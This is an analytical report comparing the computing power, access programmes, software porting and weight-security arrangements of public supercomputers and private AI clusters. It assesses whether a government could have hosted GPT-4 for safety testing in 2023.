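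## How the machines compare on one scale

Counts of accelerators are a poor guide to a machine's speed because the chips differ so much. One H100 does as much 16-bit arithmetic as eight V100s. On paper, Inflection AI's 3,584 H100s in June 2023 were slightly faster than all 27,648 V100s in the US government's Summit. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each one gives a fairer comparison:

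useful speed = number of accelerators × peak 16-bit speed of each × utilisation

The chips' peak speeds, taken from their makers' data sheets, are 125 trillion FLOP/s for the V100, 275 for Google's TPU v4, 312 for the A100, 383 for AMD's MI250X and 989 for the H100. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of chips by peak speed in the same way.

Two easy mistakes can each double a machine's result. The first is to use the doubled speed that Nvidia's data sheets also give for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips two of every four weights because they are zero. Ordinary language models don't have zeros in that pattern, so the lower figure is the right one. The second is to multiply the MI250X's speed by the number of GPUs, because AMD's software counts each MI250X as two. The 383 trillion operations per second is for the whole MI250X,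 so Frontier's total is that speed times its 37,632 MI250Xs, not its 75,264 GPUs.

The last column of the table shows how long each machine would take, at one-third utilisation, to do the 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP that GPT-4's training reportedly required. OpenAI reportedly achieved about that level of utilisation.

| Machine | Sector | Accelerators | Total peak, 16-bit FLOP/s | Days to train GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
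| Frontier | Public | 37,632 MI250Xs | 1.44 × 10^19 | 52 |
| Eagle, November 2023 | Private | 14,400 H100s | 1.42 × 10^19 | 52 |
| GPT-4 training cluster, as reported | Private | 25,000 A100s | 7.8 × 10^18 | 96 |
| Meta's Research SuperCluster | Private | 16,000 A100s | 5.0 × 10^18 | 150 |
| Inflection AI, June 2023 | Private | 3,584 H100s | 3.5 × 10^18 | 211 |
| Summit | Public | 27,648 V100s | 3.5 × 10^18 | 216 |
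| Perlmutter | Public | 7,168 A100s | 2.2 × 10^18 | 334 |
| OpenAI's 2020 machine | Private | 10,000 V100s | 1.25 × 10^18 | 597 |
| One TPU v4 pod | Private | 4,096 TPU v4s | 1.1 × 10^18 | 663 |
| Polaris | Public | 2,240 A100s | 7.0 × 10^17 | 1,070 |
| The UK's A100s, March 2023 | Public | 984 A100s | 3.07 × 10^17 | 2,430 |

Perlmutter's original 6,144 GPUs alone have a combined speed of 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The British row is the total for three separate machines. Aurora is missing because researchers couldn't use it in 2023. Intel advertises about 830 trillion FLOP/s for each of Aurora's GPUs, which would put the machine at the top with 5.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

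Inflection's planned cluster of 22,000 H100s is also missing. The Next Platform's *Lining Up The “El Capitan” Supercomputer Against The AI Upstarts* gives it 21.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak performance.

### Frontier and the GPT-4 cluster

Frontier, a US government machine, was nearly twice as fast in theoretical peak speed as the cluster on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If OpenAI used 20,000 A100s, which is SemiAnalysis's later figure, Frontier was 2.3 times as fast.

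The leak gives both the total arithmetic and the length of the run, 90 to 100 days, which together imply a useful speed of 2.5 to 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The number of A100s matters less here, because fewer chips would have reached the same speed at higher utilisation. Frontier would have matched that speed at a utilisation of 17% to 19%. Summit would have needed 72% to 80%, far above what OpenAI reportedly managed on newer chips, and Perlmutter couldn't have reached it even at 100%. Of the American public machines open to researchers in 2023, only Frontier had the raw speed to train a GPT-4 in about three months, and only if it ran nothing else.

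Frontier's lead had nearly disappeared by November 2023, when Microsoft's Eagle came within about 1% of its 16-bit speed. Eagle did this with 14,400 H100s, which were only part of the machine Microsoft was building. The following May, Azure's technology chief said Microsoft was adding the equivalent of five Eagles every month, as Data Center Dynamics reported. That is roughly five Frontiers a month, though Microsoft was spreading the chips over many data centres, so they would not have formed one cluster.

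Hosting a finished model takes so little arithmetic that most of these differences don't matter for it. The 56 A100s that could have run GPT-4 have a combined peak speed of 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Britain's A100s together had only 4% of the GPT-4 cluster's speed, but more than 17 times the speed needed to run GPT-4 for a test.

### How the order changes with precision

In the November 2023 TOP500 list, Frontier scored 1,194 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s) and Eagle scored 561. The list's test solves a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. AMD designed Frontier's MI250X chips largely for scientific simulation. Based on the theoretical speeds in the list, they do 16-bit arithmetic between eight and nine times as fast as 64-bit, compared with about 17 times for Eagle's H100s.

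With 8-bit numbers, which some developers have started to use for training, the H100 doubles its speed again and the MI250X gains nothing. Frontier was about twice as fast as Eagle at 64 bits, level with it at 16 bits and half as fast at 8 bits. Sixteen bits is the fairest choice for 2023 because most large models of the time used it, but it slightly favours Frontier in any comparison with H100s.

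The Top500 is even less useful for machines without accelerators. Pilz and colleagues compare Eagle with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that runs on CPUs. Eagle is only 1.3 times as fast on the list's test, but nearly seven times as fast at 8 bits. James (2026) reports in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* that LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with no GPUs, has ranked first in the world since June 2026. Its score of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s shows that it is very good at 64-bit equations, but is almost no help to someone choosing a machine to run a language model.

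### What peak speed leaves out

How close a machine gets to its peak speed depends on the job. The HPL-MxP benchmark solves the same sort of equations as the Top500 test, but mostly at lower precision. Frontier has scored 11.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s on it and Aurora 11.6 × 10^18, according to MEA Tech Watch. Frontier's score is over three quarters of its 16-bit peak, while Aurora's is less than a quarter of the peak implied by Intel's advertised speed. Multiplying the number of chips by peak speed per chip suggests that Aurora should be nearly four times as fast as Frontier, but the two are about equal on this benchmark.

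Frontier reaches three quarters of its peak on the benchmark, but it might not do so when training a language model. The benchmark is one very large, regular calculation that engineers have spent years tuning. Training involves many smaller steps, with pauses while the chips exchange results, and it needs software written for those chips. Pilz and colleagues mention a more recent AMD chip, the MI300X, which is faster than the H100 on paper. SemiAnalysis found it less useful for large-scale training because of its software.

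The network also affects how much of the peak a job can use. Each MI250X in Frontier has a 200-gigabit connection to the rest of the machine, and each H100 in Eagle has a 400-gigabit one. Since the H100 also does more than twice the arithmetic, the two machines have about the same network bandwidth relative to their speed. The difference is much larger inside a node, where an H100 can send 450 GB per second to the other seven H100s, nine times what a link between two of Frontier's MI250Xs carries each way.

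Pilz and colleagues say that an owner can fix a poor network between servers for about 10–20% of the cost of the machine, which is partly why they count badly connected machines at full speed. But a tester borrowing a public machine for a week has to use the existing network, and nobody can easily replace the links inside a node.

For generating text, how fast chips read memory usually matters more than how fast they do arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for sale in China, which has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but matches it on some inference jobs because it reads memory so fast. The accelerators in Frontier, a public machine, can together read about 120,000 TB per second, compared with 48,000 for those in Microsoft's Eagle and 40,000 to 50,000 for those in the reported GPT-4 cluster. Eagle had caught up with Frontier in arithmetic,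 but Frontier was 2.5 times as fast at reading memory, the measure that best suits a hosted test.

These totals are for whole machines, but a project on a shared machine gets only part of the machine for part of the time. A tenth of Frontier has the peak speed of about 4,600 A100s, less than a fifth of the GPT-4 cluster. A hundredth has the peak speed of about 460 A100s, slightly more than the number in Tursa, Britain's largest A100 machine in March 2023.

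### Who owned the computing power

The table lists only the machines most relevant to hosting. Pilz and colleagues' dataset shows how AI computing power was divided more generally. They began with 825 entries, removed planned machines, likely duplicates and doubtful cases, and analysed the remaining 470. They class a machine as public if a government or university owns it, private if a company owns it, and mixed if a company owns it but a government paid for more than a quarter of it.

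The public share of the total 16-bit speed fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share roughly doubled to 80%. The speed of the fastest company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the fastest public ones grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, companies' lead doubles about every two years. Epoch AI reports that the combined speed of all machines in the dataset grew at similar rates, 2.7-fold a year in the private sector and 1.8-fold in the public sector.

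Both sectors bought better chips as they came out, but they differed mainly in how many they bought. The number of chips in the leading company machines grew about 1.8-fold a year, compared with about 1.1-fold in the leading public ones (taking each machine at its fastest precision). Among the US government's flagships, Summit has 27,648 accelerators and Frontier has 37,632. El Capitan, the weapons laboratories' machine that went into service in 2024, has 44,544, according to the technical reference page *El Capitan*. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion, whereas Frontier and El Capitan cost $600 million each.

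Frontier was still first in the paper's list of the world's leading AI machines in June 2023, but a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s had replaced it by June 2024. The list covers only known machines, and Google in particular could have had a bigger one. Even so, a government that wanted to test frontier models in 2023 had little time left in which a public machine could compete with the largest known company clusters.

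The dataset covers 10–20% of capacity, and its coverage is uneven. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. Only about half of the 25 largest known training runs have a plausible matching machine in the dataset. Governments publish much more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably above 80%. In the extreme case where the dataset had every public and mixed machine but only 15% of private capacity, companies would own about 96% of the total. The dataset also leaves out machines with less than 1% of the leading machine's speed, including many university clusters, which slightly overstates the private share.

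Two errors in the paper affect public machines. A footnote gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. The paper's own table has 3.46 × 10^18, and only that figure fits the statement that Colossus is over 50 times as fast as Summit. The paper also understates Aurora's peak speed. Aurora's type of GPU accounts for 0.3% of the dataset's 16-bit speed, or about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole machine, but Aurora's benchmark score is more than three times that, and a benchmark score can't exceed a machine's peak speed. The low figure probably leaves out the parts of the chip that specialise in AI arithmetic. Correcting it would add a few percentage points to the public share in 2025 but wouldn't change the trend.

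A separate estimate is based on how many chips each company acquired, so it doesn't depend on finding secret clusters. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All other companies, governments and universities owned the remaining 29%.

### The ratio in 2026

In March 2025, El Capitan had 22% of the speed of Colossus, or the equivalent of about 44,000 H100s. It is still the highest-ranked American machine on the November 2026 Top500 list, second to China's LineShine (Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026)).

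Companies have since built far larger sites. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI had observed by late May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, which it estimates is equivalent to 760,000 H100s. El Capitan had about 6% of Prometheus's computing power, and Aurora at its advertised speed had 7%. Epoch AI also expected xAI's second Colossus site to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July, in which case El Capitan would have 4% of that site's computing power.

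These ratios are rough because a data centre may hold several clusters that don't work on one job, and a government may have a newer AI machine that it hasn't entered in the Top500. The list is certainly missing a lot. Only 27 new systems joined it in November 2026, the fewest in its history, although the largest AI data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024.

A public machine with 6% of the speed of the largest private site would be far too slow to train a rival to the newest models. Hosting a model, however, depends on memory, and El Capitan has about 5,700 TB, enough for almost 1,600 copies of GPT-4's reported weights.

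## Getting time, software and staff on a public machine

Eight of Frontier's nodes could have held GPT-4, but a tester in 2023 would first have had to be granted access to them. The Department of Energy's centres measure time in node-hours (one node for one hour). If the 20-million-token test took two days on eight Frontier nodes, it would have used 384 node-hours. An agent test with a billion tokens would have used about 1,400 to 7,100 node-hours at the speed of the 56 A100s, and perhaps twice that with Frontier's slower links. Frontier has over 80 million node-hours in a year, which is far more than either test needed.

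### The Energy Department's programmes

INCITE, the annual competition that gives most large projects their computing time, ran on a schedule that didn't suit a safety test. It allocates up to 60% of the available time on Frontier and Argonne's main machines. OLCF (2023) invited proposals from universities, companies and government agencies around the world, including proposals in machine learning. The application window for 2024 ran from 10 April to 16 June 2023, according to ALCF's *U.S. Department of Energy’s INCITE Program seeks proposals for 2024* (2023). It closed two days before Ian Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce.

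Panels of scientists then spend four months judging the proposals, and each centre's staff check whether the applicants' code is ready to run. Under the rules INCITE (2023) published that April, having code that is ready to run isn't enough to win computing time, so a proposal to test someone else's model would also have had to compete on scientific merit.

INCITE's awards are also far too large for this purpose. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* gives an expected range of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per award for 2027. The smallest award would be enough to run eight Frontier nodes continuously for seven years. Training GPT-4 on Frontier would have taken about 12 million node-hours, or six awards at the top of the range.

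The second programme is the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after the department's office for advanced computing research. Government agencies can apply without the department's sponsorship, according to the Department of Energy's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)*. For the year starting on 1 July 2023, applicants had to submit a short pre-proposal by 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Full proposals were due by 17 February, and decisions came in late May. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) reports that the department has since dropped the pre-proposal and now makes awards for up to three years.

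ALCC might have helped, because its remit includes projects "that respond to national emergencies", according to insideHPC's *ASCR Announces 2022 Leadership Computing Challenge* (2022). In 2020 it supplied the Summit hours for a consortium of COVID-19 researchers, which shared 2,328,000 node-hours among 21 projects (OLCF (2021)). The department could therefore allocate large amounts of time quickly, but someone senior would have had to decide that testing GPT-4 was a national emergency.

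Each centre's director can also allocate about 10% of the machine's time, and this was the only ordinary route that could have been fast enough for a test needed within weeks. Researchers can apply at any time. A typical discretionary project on Frontier gets 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*. That would be enough for around 40 to 50 two-day tests, or for at least one agent test with a billion tokens. These projects have medium priority, whereas INCITE and ALCC projects have high priority (OLCF's *Getting Started*).

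| Programme | Share of time | When to apply | Earliest start for a team formed in mid-June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | 10 April to 16 June 2023 | January 2025 |
| ALCC | 10–30% (2026 call) | November 2022, then February 2023 | July 2024 |
| Director's discretionary | About 10% | Any time | Within weeks |

The first two start dates assume that the programmes kept to the same calendar the following year.

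A director could still have refused. ALCF's *Director's Discretionary Allocation Program* describes Argonne's version as a way to prepare for a larger award, and applicants have to show that they need one of the country's biggest machines. That is hard to show for a job that uses less than a thousandth of Frontier. The DOE Office of Science explains that directors may also use this time for their centre's strategic goals, which would have given a tester a better argument. Before April 2023, a tester could have asked Oak Ridge only for time on Summit, because Frontier had not yet opened to OLCF's users.

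### Perlmutter, ACCESS and the British research councils

Researchers could also get time on Perlmutter outside its main annual awards. Office of Science managers award most of the machine's time once a year, for research within the office's mission. But NERSC controls a director's reserve and a pool for exploratory projects, and it accepts exploratory requests at any time, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*.

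ACCESS, the National Science Foundation's system for university machines, was easier to enter. Researchers can request the three smaller of its four award sizes at any time, and the smallest requires little more than a short project description. However, GPT-4 would have needed a quarter to a half of the main A100s on Delta, the University of Illinois's machine, and an ACCESS award doesn't oblige the university to free that many at once.

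Britain had no obvious equivalent of the discretionary route for a government team. The research councils allocated time on ARCHER2 through research grants, themed calls and scientific consortia, and a panel made the decisions. A department could have tried to buy time, as some companies do, but the UK government's compute review found little capacity for paying customers outside the Hartree Centre, which was set up to help industry. The review also found that users of public machines often have to publish their results. This requirement puts off companies with trade secrets, and it would have been a serious problem for a test with questions about pathogens.

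### How full the machines were

For its March 2023 review, the UK government's panel collected figures from the directors of the public facilities. ARCHER2 had averaged 88% use since its launch. Baskerville averaged 82% in 2022, with a peak of 96%, and JADE had reached its target of 80% of the time available to academics. CSD3, the Cambridge machine best suited to GPT-4, had allocated all its time six months ahead. DiRAC was "120% oversubscribed", which probably means that physicists asked for 2.2 times the time available, but could also mean 1.2 times.

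Average use of 82% leaves little room for a visitor, because the free nodes at any moment are the gaps between other people's jobs. The panel treated anything above 80% as close to full. On Baskerville, which has 208 A100s, 82% use leaves 37 chips free, while GPT-4 needs 92. At the 96% peak, only eight were free.

The American machines were at least as busy. Perlmutter ran at nearly 95% use in the second half of 2023. For 2024, INCITE received 108 proposals for more than 103.5 million node-hours across three machines, HPCwire reported, and made 75 awards. Even so, *High-Performance Computing Facility 2023 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2024) quotes an Oak Ridge user who praised "reasonable queue times for the majority of the year". ARCHER2 has since become busier, with 94% use in the first three months of 2026, according to *SP Report 26Q1* (Beech-Brandt, Smith and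 colleagues, 2026).

A test on a fully booked machine is more disruptive when the machine is small. On Frontier, nobody would have noticed the loss of eight nodes. On Cambridge's CSD3, a test would have taken 56 of 320 GPUs for up to 18 hours. Cambridge had already promised all of CSD3's time, so the test would have used hours that researchers were counting on.

### Batch queues and a model that has to wait for questions

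Most people who use a public supercomputer write a script that names the program, the number of nodes and the maximum running time, then submit it to a scheduler, which starts the job when enough nodes are free. In *Slurm on Frontier*, Papatheodore (2023) taught new users that a batch script runs "at a later time". Frontier also has an interactive mode for working live, but users still have to wait for free nodes and lose them at the time limit.

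Training suits this system well because it keeps every GPU busy and runs unattended. If the time runs out, engineers can restart it from the last saved copy of the model. Testing a model on a fixed list of questions suits the system almost as well, because a script can load the model, write its answers to a file and stop.

In red-teaming, a person tries to provoke dangerous answers from a model and reads each reply before deciding what to type next. GPUs reserved for this work sit idle most of the day with the model in their memory. Testers using an API aren't charged for idle time, because other customers are using the same GPUs, but on a public machine every hour counts against the project's allocation.

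The project could have obtained enough computing time. Running GPT-4 on eight Frontier nodes would use 5,760 node-hours in a 30-day month, so a typical discretionary award would keep it running day and night for 11 to 15 weeks. The time limits on individual jobs are a bigger obstacle. OLCF's current rules limit jobs on up to 91 nodes to two hours, while jobs on 184 nodes or more can run for twelve. Jobs on more than 5,644 nodes also enter the queue as if they had already waited eight days. OLCF favours large jobs because the Energy Department wants much of Frontier's time to go to work that no smaller machine could do. The limits may have been somewhat different in 2023, but the mandate was the same.

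Frontier now also has a queue for small, long jobs, which can use up to 64 nodes for 24 hours. Each user can have one job running and one waiting. A test team could keep GPT-4 running for a day, but would then have to wait for the next job to start and load 3.6 TB of weights again. This is inconvenient but workable, even for an agent that needs ten hours for one attempt. Two-hour jobs would be too short for such an agent unless someone wrote software to save and resume its work.

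A better solution is a reservation, which blocks a set of nodes for one project. OLCF gives a live demonstration at a conference as an example of a good reason for one. It charges for the whole reserved period, used or not, and cancels the reservation if activity drops below half the reserved nodes for more than 30 minutes. Reservations existed in 2023. Participants in Papatheodore's tutorial that May had 18 nodes to practise on, more than twice as many as GPT-4 needs. Reserving that many for several weeks would have required the support of the centre's management.

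### CUDA, ROCm and the developer's code

A tester with reserved nodes still needs software that runs on them. AI programmers usually write in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes the heavy arithmetic to small routines written for a particular make of chip. On Nvidia's GPUs these routines rely on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and AMD's equivalent is ROCm. PyTorch works with both, so a simple model may move from one to the other with few changes. Code for a very large model is harder to move because its engineers have usually replaced the slowest steps with hand-written CUDA, which doesn't run on AMD's chips.

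OpenAI reportedly built GPT-4 on A100s. The model's code would probably have run on Perlmutter, Polaris or the Cambridge machine with modest changes, but running it on Frontier would have required a port to ROCm. Google's models would have been awkward to run on any of the public machines, because Google writes its code for its own TPUs, which none of them had.

The tester would also have needed a program that combines GPT-4's 1.8 trillion weights correctly and routes each token to its experts. OpenAI would have had to supply its inference code or describe the design in enough detail for someone to rewrite it.

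### Oak Ridge's language model trials

The best evidence of how much work the move to AMD took comes from Oak Ridge staff. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) describes how they adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a widely used training program that Nvidia and Microsoft had developed for Nvidia's chips.

The team used an automatic tool to translate the CUDA code into HIP, AMD's similar language. Megatron-DeepSpeed normally compiles some of its routines at run time. This failed on ROCm, AMD's software platform, so the team switched the feature off and compiled all the routines in advance. They also rewrote the start-up procedure so that every process could find the first node. Some essential Nvidia libraries had no ready AMD version, so the team worked with AMD's developers to get working versions. They also adapted FlashAttention,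 a faster way of computing attention, which raised the speed by up to 30%.

Dash and colleagues next had to divide a model among the GPUs. They kept each layer within one node, put different groups of layers on different nodes, and ran several copies of the whole model at once on different text. To find good settings for a model of GPT-3's size, they ran an automated search on 128 nodes, in jobs of up to 20 minutes. Many jobs crashed, mostly from running out of memory.

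| Model | Speed per "GPU" | Utilisation | "GPUs" in the largest trial | MI250X cards | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion parameters | 73.5 trillion FLOP/s | 38% | – | – | – |
| 175 billion | 69.2 trillion FLOP/s | 36% | 1,024 | 512 | 128 |
| 1 trillion | 61.2 trillion FLOP/s | 32% | 3,072 | 1,536 | 384 |

According to a footnote, the "1024 and 3072 MI250X GPUs" in the abstract are half-cards, each of which AMD's software counts as one GPU. The largest trial therefore used 1,536 full MI250X cards, about 4% of the machine.

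These were also speed trials and didn't produce a usable model. The team trained the trillion-parameter model for ten iterations (updates of its weights) and stated that finishing a model was not their aim. They estimated that training such a model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the speed they measured, 1,536 cards would need about 20 years to do this.

They did show that adding nodes slowed each GPU only slightly. When they tripled the number of GPUs and gave each copy of the model the same amount of text as before, every GPU kept its full speed. When they instead held the total amount of text per update constant, the largest trial reached 87% of the ideal speed.

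The results make it more believable that Frontier could have trained a model like GPT-4, which would have required 17% to 19% utilisation across the whole machine. Dash and colleagues reached 32% with a trillion-parameter model. That figure counts all the arithmetic the chips did, including some they repeated to save memory. The team found that the total was close to the useful arithmetic, but even if a quarter of it was repetition, useful utilisation was 24%.

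Frontier had the raw speed, but it is an open question whether anyone in 2023 could have used the whole machine, rather than 4% of it, to train one language model. One copy of the trillion-parameter model takes 512 half-cards, so the full machine holds 147 copies. In the trials each copy processed 1,600 texts per update, which would mean about 235,000 texts across the full machine. The largest batch the team knew of for an open model was around 8,000 texts, and they warned that training can go wrong with very large batches. A batch of 8,000 would give each of the 147 copies about 54 texts. Within each copy the texts pass through 64 groups of half-cards in sequence, and 54 texts are too few to keep all the groups busy.

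None of this affects a hosted test, which needs one copy of the model and no updates. The porting work matters much more, and it went on for years. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) reports that a better way of dividing up the weights made training up to 40.5% faster per GPU than a basic method, and that adapting it to Frontier's links added another 70.7%. By 2026 much of the difficulty had gone. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that three weapons laboratories continued training Meta's Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and that the same portable code scaled well on both Nvidia's H100s and AMD's MI300As.

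### Finished models from public machines

Two other projects had already produced complete language models on public supercomputers. One was BLOOM, the French model about the size of GPT-3. Training it took four months on 384 A100s in the Jean Zay supercomputer, or roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours. That is a fiftieth of what training GPT-4 reportedly took, but over a thousand times what a question-and-answer test of GPT-4 needs.

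The American company Together and several research groups trained the RedPajama-INCITE models on Summit, using an INCITE award from autumn 2022, and released the first of them in May 2023. They trained the larger model, which has about 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with 3,072 V100s, about a ninth of Summit's GPUs. This took roughly a five-hundredth of the arithmetic used to train GPT-4. Summit was awkward to use because few ready-made AI packages existed for its IBM processors.

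A public machine could run a large language model for months, and its managers would sometimes give one project hundreds or thousands of GPUs. But both teams had advantages that a government tester with OpenAI's model would have lacked. They wanted to publish their models, which is what these machines are for, and they had written or adapted their own code, so they could change whatever didn't work.

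### The engineers

Dash and colleagues' paper has eight authors, seven of them at Oak Ridge. They worked with Frontier every day and could read the open code they used, but they still needed AMD's help. Hogarth's department had started with a single frontier AI researcher.

The computing centres provide support. Abraham and colleagues report that OLCF's staff received 3,619 requests for help in 2023 and addressed 97% of them within three working days, though "addressed" includes telling the user how the staff will deal with the problem. The staff also held office hours twice a week and started a series of courses on AI tools. This support helps with a broken network setting or a missing library, but it wouldn't have helped much with a fault deep in OpenAI's code, which OpenAI might not have let the staff see. The UK government's panel heard about a shortage of skills more often than about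 any other problem.

A hosted test would probably have needed two or three engineers who had run very large models, someone from the computing centre, and an engineer from the developer who knew the code. The developer's engineer would have been the hardest to replace, and on an Nvidia machine might have got the model running almost alone.

### A schedule from request to first result

The times below are estimates for a hypothetical case in which Hogarth's team asked for discretionary time on Monday 19 June 2023, the day after his appointment, and OpenAI had already agreed to hand over GPT-4's weights and code.

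| Step | Frontier | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the request | 2–4 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
| Accounts, data transfer and basic software | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
| Getting the model to run | 4–12 weeks | 1–3 weeks |
| Checking its answers against the API | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
| Running 20 million tokens, including queues | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | 9–21 weeks | 6–12 weeks |
| First result | 21 August to 13 November | 31 July to 11 September |

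The third step has the widest range because nobody can know in advance how many routines will fail on AMD's chips. If ten problems came up one after another and each took the support staff three working days, those problems alone would take six weeks. The comparison with the API is included because a faulty port can produce fluent text that is slightly wrong, and a tester might mistake the errors for the model's own behaviour.

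Frontier was nominally faster, but Perlmutter was the better choice for urgent work. The Cambridge machine could have matched Perlmutter's schedule only if its managers had broken their promises to other users; otherwise, new work would have had to wait behind a six-month backlog. Testing the same model again would have required only the last step, while a new version with the same design would have required the last two, which would have taken two or three weeks.

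## Where the model's weights would sit

A test of GPT-4 on Perlmutter might have produced results in six to twelve weeks, but only if OpenAI had already agreed to share the weights. OpenAI had strong reasons to refuse, because the weights are a developer's most valuable file. Training GPT-4 reportedly took 56 million GPU-hours, which would cost $56 million at a dollar an hour. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model on about 56 A100s without repeating that training. They could also fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and OpenAI would have no way to monitor their use or stop it.

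The file is also easy to move. At its reported 3.6 TB, it fits on one portable hard drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can copy it in about 50 minutes. OpenAI had more reason to be careful after Meta's LLaMA models leaked. In February 2023, Meta offered them free to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted the weights on an internet forum. OpenAI had more to lose than Meta because it charged for GPT-4's answers.

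*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) links outside testing to seven risks, including theft, accidental exposure, stolen logins, tampering with the model, and access that continues after the test has ended. The paper, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on discussions with 39 experts and had support from Google. It covers private testers and leaves out government regulators, but the risks to the weights are much the same for both. It found no widely accepted framework that matches types of test with the access they need and the security risks they bring. If none existed in 2026, an official in 2023 would have had to negotiate the terms with OpenAI from scratch.

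### What a machine would have had to offer

OpenAI would first have wanted to know who else used the machine. On a typical public supercomputer, everyone logs in through the same few servers and keeps files on the same storage system. File permissions keep users out of each other's data, but an administrator, or an intruder who gains administrator privileges, can read all of it. In May 2020, EPCC closed ARCHER, the predecessor of ARCHER2, to its users for more than a week after intruders broke into its login servers. There were similar attacks on other academic supercomputers in Europe that month.

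A machine holding GPT-4 would therefore have needed separate logins, separate storage and nodes that no other project could use. It should also have had no connection to the internet, or only a very slow one. At 10 megabits per second, copying out 3.6 TB takes over a month, which gives someone time to notice the transfer.

The administrators would have needed background checks, and OpenAI would have wanted as few administrators as possible. Limiting access to the code was another reason to choose a machine with A100s over Frontier, where porting GPT-4 could have meant showing OpenAI's code to AMD's developers as well.

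Encrypting the stored weights protects them if someone steals a disk, provided the key is kept elsewhere. The weights are still exposed while the model runs, because the chips have to calculate with the decrypted values. The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU that could shield its memory from the server's administrators. The main public machines of 2023 had V100s, A100s or MI250Xs, which lack this feature. An administrator could in principle have copied the weights from memory during a test, so the developer would still have had to trust the staff.

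OpenAI would also have wanted a log of everyone who opened the weights file and of every large transfer out of the machine. But a complete log would include the tester's questions, which could be the most sensitive part of the test. The two sides could have agreed to record who read the weights and how many bytes left the machine, but not the text of the conversations. Someone would have had to watch the log during the test, because a thief with a fast connection could copy the weights in less than an hour.

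The last condition is a contract that states who pays if the weights leak. OpenAI's losses could have been far larger than any computing centre's budget. American agencies generally can't promise to cover an unlimited loss, because federal law forbids them to commit money that Congress hasn't granted. British ministers normally have to notify Parliament before giving a large guarantee. The likely compromise was a cap on damages, with OpenAI bearing the rest of the risk. The contract would also have needed an end date and a way to confirm that the centre had deleted every copy, including backups.

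### Open-science, classified and rented machines

Perlmutter had suitable chips but was a poor place to keep model weights secret, because NERSC's thousands of users needed to log in over the internet and move large amounts of data in and out. Frontier's centre had fewer users, but still had well over a thousand logins to protect.

An open-science centre could isolate part of its machine. Oak Ridge already used a system called Citadel to let approved projects process protected data, such as medical records, on its supercomputers. The US national plan later included a similar service for sensitive data, NAIRR-Secure. Citadel would have been a reasonable starting point, but Oak Ridge would have had to persuade OpenAI that it could also keep out a foreign intelligence service.

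Classified machines such as Sierra, at Livermore, offered much better protection. They are not connected to the internet, and everyone who uses or maintains them has a security clearance. These protections also slow testing. Staff have to bring in each new version of the model or its software through a controlled transfer. OpenAI's engineer would have needed a clearance, which can take months, before helping with a fault. The testers would also have needed permission before sharing their findings with OpenAI, since the model's answers might contain classified information.

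A government could also have rented an enclave, a group of servers in a commercial cloud that no other customer can reach. An enclave on Azure, where GPT-4 already ran, would have exposed the weights to the fewest new people. The government would have controlled the logins and could have hidden its questions from OpenAI. It would still have depended on Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, to run the hardware and keep the government's systems separate from OpenAI's.

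| | Open-science machine | Classified machine | Rented cloud enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | Thousands, in many countries | Only people with clearance | None on the same servers |
| People who could reach the weights | The centre's administrators | Administrators with clearance | The tester's and cloud company's administrators |
| Internet connection | Yes, for the other users | None | The tester decides |
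| Help from the developer's engineer | Easy to arrange | Requires a clearance | Easy to arrange |
| Classified questions | Not allowed | Allowed | Only in a cloud approved for them |

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection, after about 18 months of work. The installation supports the technical case for an enclave, but the time it took suggests that a classified one would not have been ready for a test in summer 2023. An enclave for unclassified questions would have been much easier to set up.

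### The four choices in 2023

A government that wanted to test GPT-4 could have asked for API access, worked on OpenAI's machines, or hosted the model either in a rented enclave or on a public machine.

Testing on the developer's machines can give a tester much deeper access to the model than an API does. The tester visits the developer's office or logs in to its internal systems, and the developer can provide tools for fine-tuning the model or reading the numbers inside it without moving the weights. However, the tester depends on the developer's staff to set up each experiment, and everything the tester types passes through the developer's computers.

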